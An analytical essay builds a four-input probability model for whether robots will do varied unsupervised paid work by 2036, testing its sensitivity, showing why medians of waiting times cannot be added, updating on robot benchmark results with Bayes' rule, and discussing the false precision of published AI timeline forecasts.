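Most robotics forecasts give a single date, so it is hard to tell whether two forecasters disagree about AI methods or about how long robots take to become reliable. A small model can separate these questions. It uses illustrative guesses to estimate the chance that, by the end of 2036, robots will do varied paid work without anyone standing by to intervene.

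### A model with four inputs

Let q be the chance that current AI methods, with ordinary improvements, are enough for such robots. If they are, s is the chance that the robots arrive within ten years. If they aren't, robots must wait for a paradigm shift and then for the method-to-robot lag of L years, so the shift has to come in the first 10 − L years. The t/(t + a) rule, where a is the age of the paradigm being replaced, gives the chance of that. The whole forecast is

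P = q × s + (1 − q) × (10 − L)/(10 − L + a).

Transformers are nine years old, so a is 9. If a shift is needed, the chance of capable robots within ten years is then 47% with a lag of two years, 36% with five and 18% with eight. If q is 0.5, s is 0.8 and L is 5, current methods contribute 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percentage points, and a shift contributes 0.5 × 0.36, or 18 points. The total chance of capable robots within ten years is therefore about 58%.

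The five-year lag is arguably optimistic. Deep learning, reinforcement learning and transformers took five to nine years to reach paid robot work, and those jobs were narrower. Astral Codex Ten expects a shorter lag next time, because companies already have the computing power to scale up a new method. That computing power would help with training, but much less with finding rare failures on real robots. Because rare failures held up driverless cars for so long, s may also be too high.

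### Which input matters most?

Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Input | Values tried | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| q, chance that current methods are enough | 0.2 to 0.8 | 45% to 71% |
| a, age of the paradigm to be replaced | 16 to 2 years | 52% to 76% |
| s, chance of robots in ten years if they are | 0.5 to 0.9 | 43% to 63% |
| L, method-to-robot lag | 8 to 2 years | 49% to 64% |

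Setting all four to their least favourable values gives 19%, and setting all four to their most favourable gives 88%.

Over these ranges, q changes the forecast most, though only slightly more than a does. Most of the effect of a comes from the value 2, which assumes that any advance as big as reasoning models would be the shift that robots need. But if an advance that small were enough, current methods with ordinary improvements would be more or less enough too, and q already includes that possibility. Raising a from 9 (the transformer) to 16 (deep learning) lowers the forecast only from 58% to 52%.

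The ranking also depends on how widely estimates of each input vary. A ten-point change in s moves the forecast by five points and a ten-point change in q moves it by 4.4, but q matters more because informed people disagree about it so much. Sarma and colleagues describe a closely related question, whether scaling is enough for AGI, as arguably the central disagreement in the field.

The effect of q depends on the gap between the two routes, which is 80% − 36% = 44 points at the starting values. If a is 2, the chance through a shift rises to 71% and q has little effect. Whether the current method is a dead end therefore makes little difference to the forecast of someone who expects a new one very soon.

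Even if current methods have no chance, the next shift must be as big as deep learning, and the lag is eight years, the model still gives a forecast of 11%. Someone who puts it at 5% must think that the lag is even longer or that robots need more than one breakthrough.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an economics paper about how households save when they expect AI to transform the economy, allows for the second possibility. In its model, AI needs an unknown number of breakthroughs of varying difficulty, each month is another chance to make one, and households revise their expectations every year. If robots need two shifts in a row, each with the same distribution of waiting times, the chance that both come within five years is about 8%, compared with 36% for one, and the total forecast drops from 58% to 44%. An eight-year lag lowers the forecast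 by less.

### Why medians can't be added

Adding the median wait for a paradigm shift to the median lag before it affects robotics can give too early a date, because either period could be long and one long delay is enough to make the total long. Suppose each is equally likely to last one, two or 12 years, regardless of how long the other lasts. Each has a median of two years, so adding the medians gives four. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 13, 13, 14, 14 and 24 years, and their median is 13.

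Waits for new methods are skewed in the same way, with a few that last far longer than the rest. If the lag is exactly five years, it simply moves every outcome five years later, and the median total is 9 + 5 = 14 years. If the lag is uncertain, the sum no longer works. Suppose it follows the same rule as the wait for a shift, but with a median of b = 5 years, and the two are independent. The chance that both are over within T years is

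T/S − (ab/S²) × ln[(T + a)(T + b)/(ab)], where S = T + a + b.

With this assumption about the lag, the probability reaches 50% at about 21 years, and the chance within ten years falls from 36% to 27%. The assumption is severe because it gives the lag a 20% chance of lasting more than 20 years. The lag for driverless cars did last that long, if we count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s. If we make the milder assumption that the lag is equally likely to be two, five or eight years, the chance within ten years is 34%.

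*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model of AI that speeds up its own research. With one set of illustrative values, growth becomes explosive after 16.65 months if progress consists of many tiny ideas. If it consists of a few large ones, the possible dates are widely spread, with a long late tail. The chance of explosive growth within a year also rises, to 14–20%, although that figure depends on how the model is calibrated. Large ideas, such as paradigm shifts, therefore widen the range of dates in both directions.

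### Waits that share a cause

Independence is a doubtful assumption because, if AI speeds up research, it should shorten both the search for a new method and the work of adapting it to robots. In the simple example, suppose one cause makes the two waits equal, at one, two or 12 years each. The total is then 2, 4 or 24 years. The median returns to four years, but the chance of each extreme rises from one in nine to one in three.

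The next table applies this to a median wait of nine years for the shift and a median lag of five years. "Fully linked" means that a short wait for the shift always comes with an equally short lag, relative to its median. The last column includes the chance that current methods are enough.

| Lag | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Within ten years | Total forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
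| Exactly five years | 8 years | 14 years | 32 years | 36% | 58% |
| Uncertain, independent | 9 years | 21 years | 54 years | 27% | 54% |
| Uncertain, fully linked | 5 years | 14 years | 42 years | 42% | 61% |

An uncertain lag pushes the late end of the range later. Linking the two waits moves the early end from nine years to five. It also moves the late end earlier, because independent waits with tails this long give two separate chances of an enormous delay. The range still widens in relative terms, from a late end about six times the early one when the waits are independent to nine times when they are linked.

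The link between progress in AI and progress in robotics is probably only partial. AI can write simulators and suggest training methods, but engineers still have to run robots to discover some faults. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* gives the example of Agility, whose older robots occasionally shut down while crouching. The cause was a chip that bent out of position over time, so faster AI research would not have made the fault appear sooner.

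Faster research would also raise s, so the two routes to capable robots tend to succeed or fail together. A forecaster who adjusts only one input after good news about AI research will change the overall forecast too little.

### Updating on a robot result

Since q matters so much, we use Bayes' rule to work out how far a new result should change it. The ratio in this rule is the chance of the result if current methods are enough divided by its chance if they aren't.

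Suppose a forecaster with q at 0.5 learns that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at Robocurve's bottle test. The forecaster guesses that a result this good had a 60% chance of appearing by now if current methods are enough and a 20% chance if they aren't. The ratio of these chances is 3, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1. That raises q to 0.75 and the forecast for capable robots from 58% to 69%.

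Then the forecaster learns that the same model had managed only five in ten before Robocurve changed the control software. Suppose there is an even chance that this software would have produced the result whether or not current methods are enough. The two probabilities become

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

The ratio falls to 1.33, q rises only to 0.57, and the forecast goes up to 61%, an update of three percentage points instead of 11.

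Such a discount is often justified. Berman and colleagues found that a model's score depended as much on the robot's body and the control interface as on the model itself. *CaP-X* (2026), the test in which models relied on human-designed building blocks, also describes a better framework that needed no extra training and came close to human reliability on several tasks.

But the discount can be too large, because control software is also part of current methods. Letting a model send several commands at once could help with almost any job, so success with that tool is evidence that current methods are enough. A routine that works only on bottles would be much weaker evidence. The size of the discount should therefore depend on whether the same software also works on tasks its designers had not seen.

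Bad results should be weighed the same way. Kiến Thức reported that nine models failed every task on Robots' Last Exam when they had to control a robot's body. The tasks are so hard that today's models might well fail them all even if their successors will do them easily. If the chance of this result was 60% with adequate methods and 90% without, the ratio is 0.67. Combined with the discounted bottle result, this puts q at 0.47 and the forecast at 57%, almost where it started.

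Ratios can be multiplied this way only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Astra also did well on RoboDojo, on LIBERO and at putting a block in a bowl. If a forecaster gave each of those results a ratio of 3 and multiplied them, q would rise from 0.5 to 0.96. But all three mostly reflect Astra being much better than earlier models at working out what to do with objects, so together they should count for little more than one result. The ratios should also be modest because robots can meet conditions that the tests didn't cover. Understanding Robots describes a robot from Fauna Robotics that could walk on almost every surface but tripped on an unusually rough carpet.

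### When a number is only false precision

Published AI forecasts have similar weaknesses, although their models are far more detailed. Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses scaling laws to estimate when people will no longer be able to tell a model's work from a human's. According to *Now this is forecasting*, a summary of the method, changing a few uncertain inputs moves the median date significantly. Sarma and colleagues report that modest changes to estimates of the brain's efficiency can move another well-known model's dates by decades. Nobody can check such models against past results, because AGI has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of specific dates as low, but that of the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as high.

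The AI Futures Project handles the problem by publishing its revisions. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that one forecaster's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports that the group felt somewhat more confident by August because its model and evidence had improved. The group's dates moved sharply again in November, however. Frequent revision is a good habit, but it also shows that the central date at any one time deserves little weight.

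Widening the input ranges doesn't help if the model has the wrong structure. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) found more problems with the group's earlier models each time the critique seemed finished, and thought that most of the objections still applied after an update. The small robot model has structural faults too. It treats whether current methods are enough as a yes-or-no question, although the successor to today's models may emerge through many small changes. It also leaves out wars, bans, recessions and the years that factories would need to make robots in large numbers.

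One crude way to allow for errors in the model's structure is to assume an 80% chance that the structure is roughly right, and to assume nothing about the probability if it is wrong. The model's forecast of 58% then contributes 0.8 × 58%, or about 46 percentage points, and the remaining 20% adds between 0 and 20 points. This gives a range of 46% to 66%, which doesn't yet include uncertainty about the inputs.

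The model is most useful for checking whether someone's beliefs fit together and finding which of them matters most. It adds only false precision when a forecaster picks inputs to reach a number they already had in mind, or quotes the 58% without the guesses behind it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that experts ranked making forecasts useful for decisions among the field's highest priorities, which suggests judging the model by the decision it would inform. A company that would build a robot factory at either 45% or 70% can safely use it, but not one whose decision depends on whether the chance is 52% or 58%, because choosing between two defensible values of *a* changes the forecast by that much.
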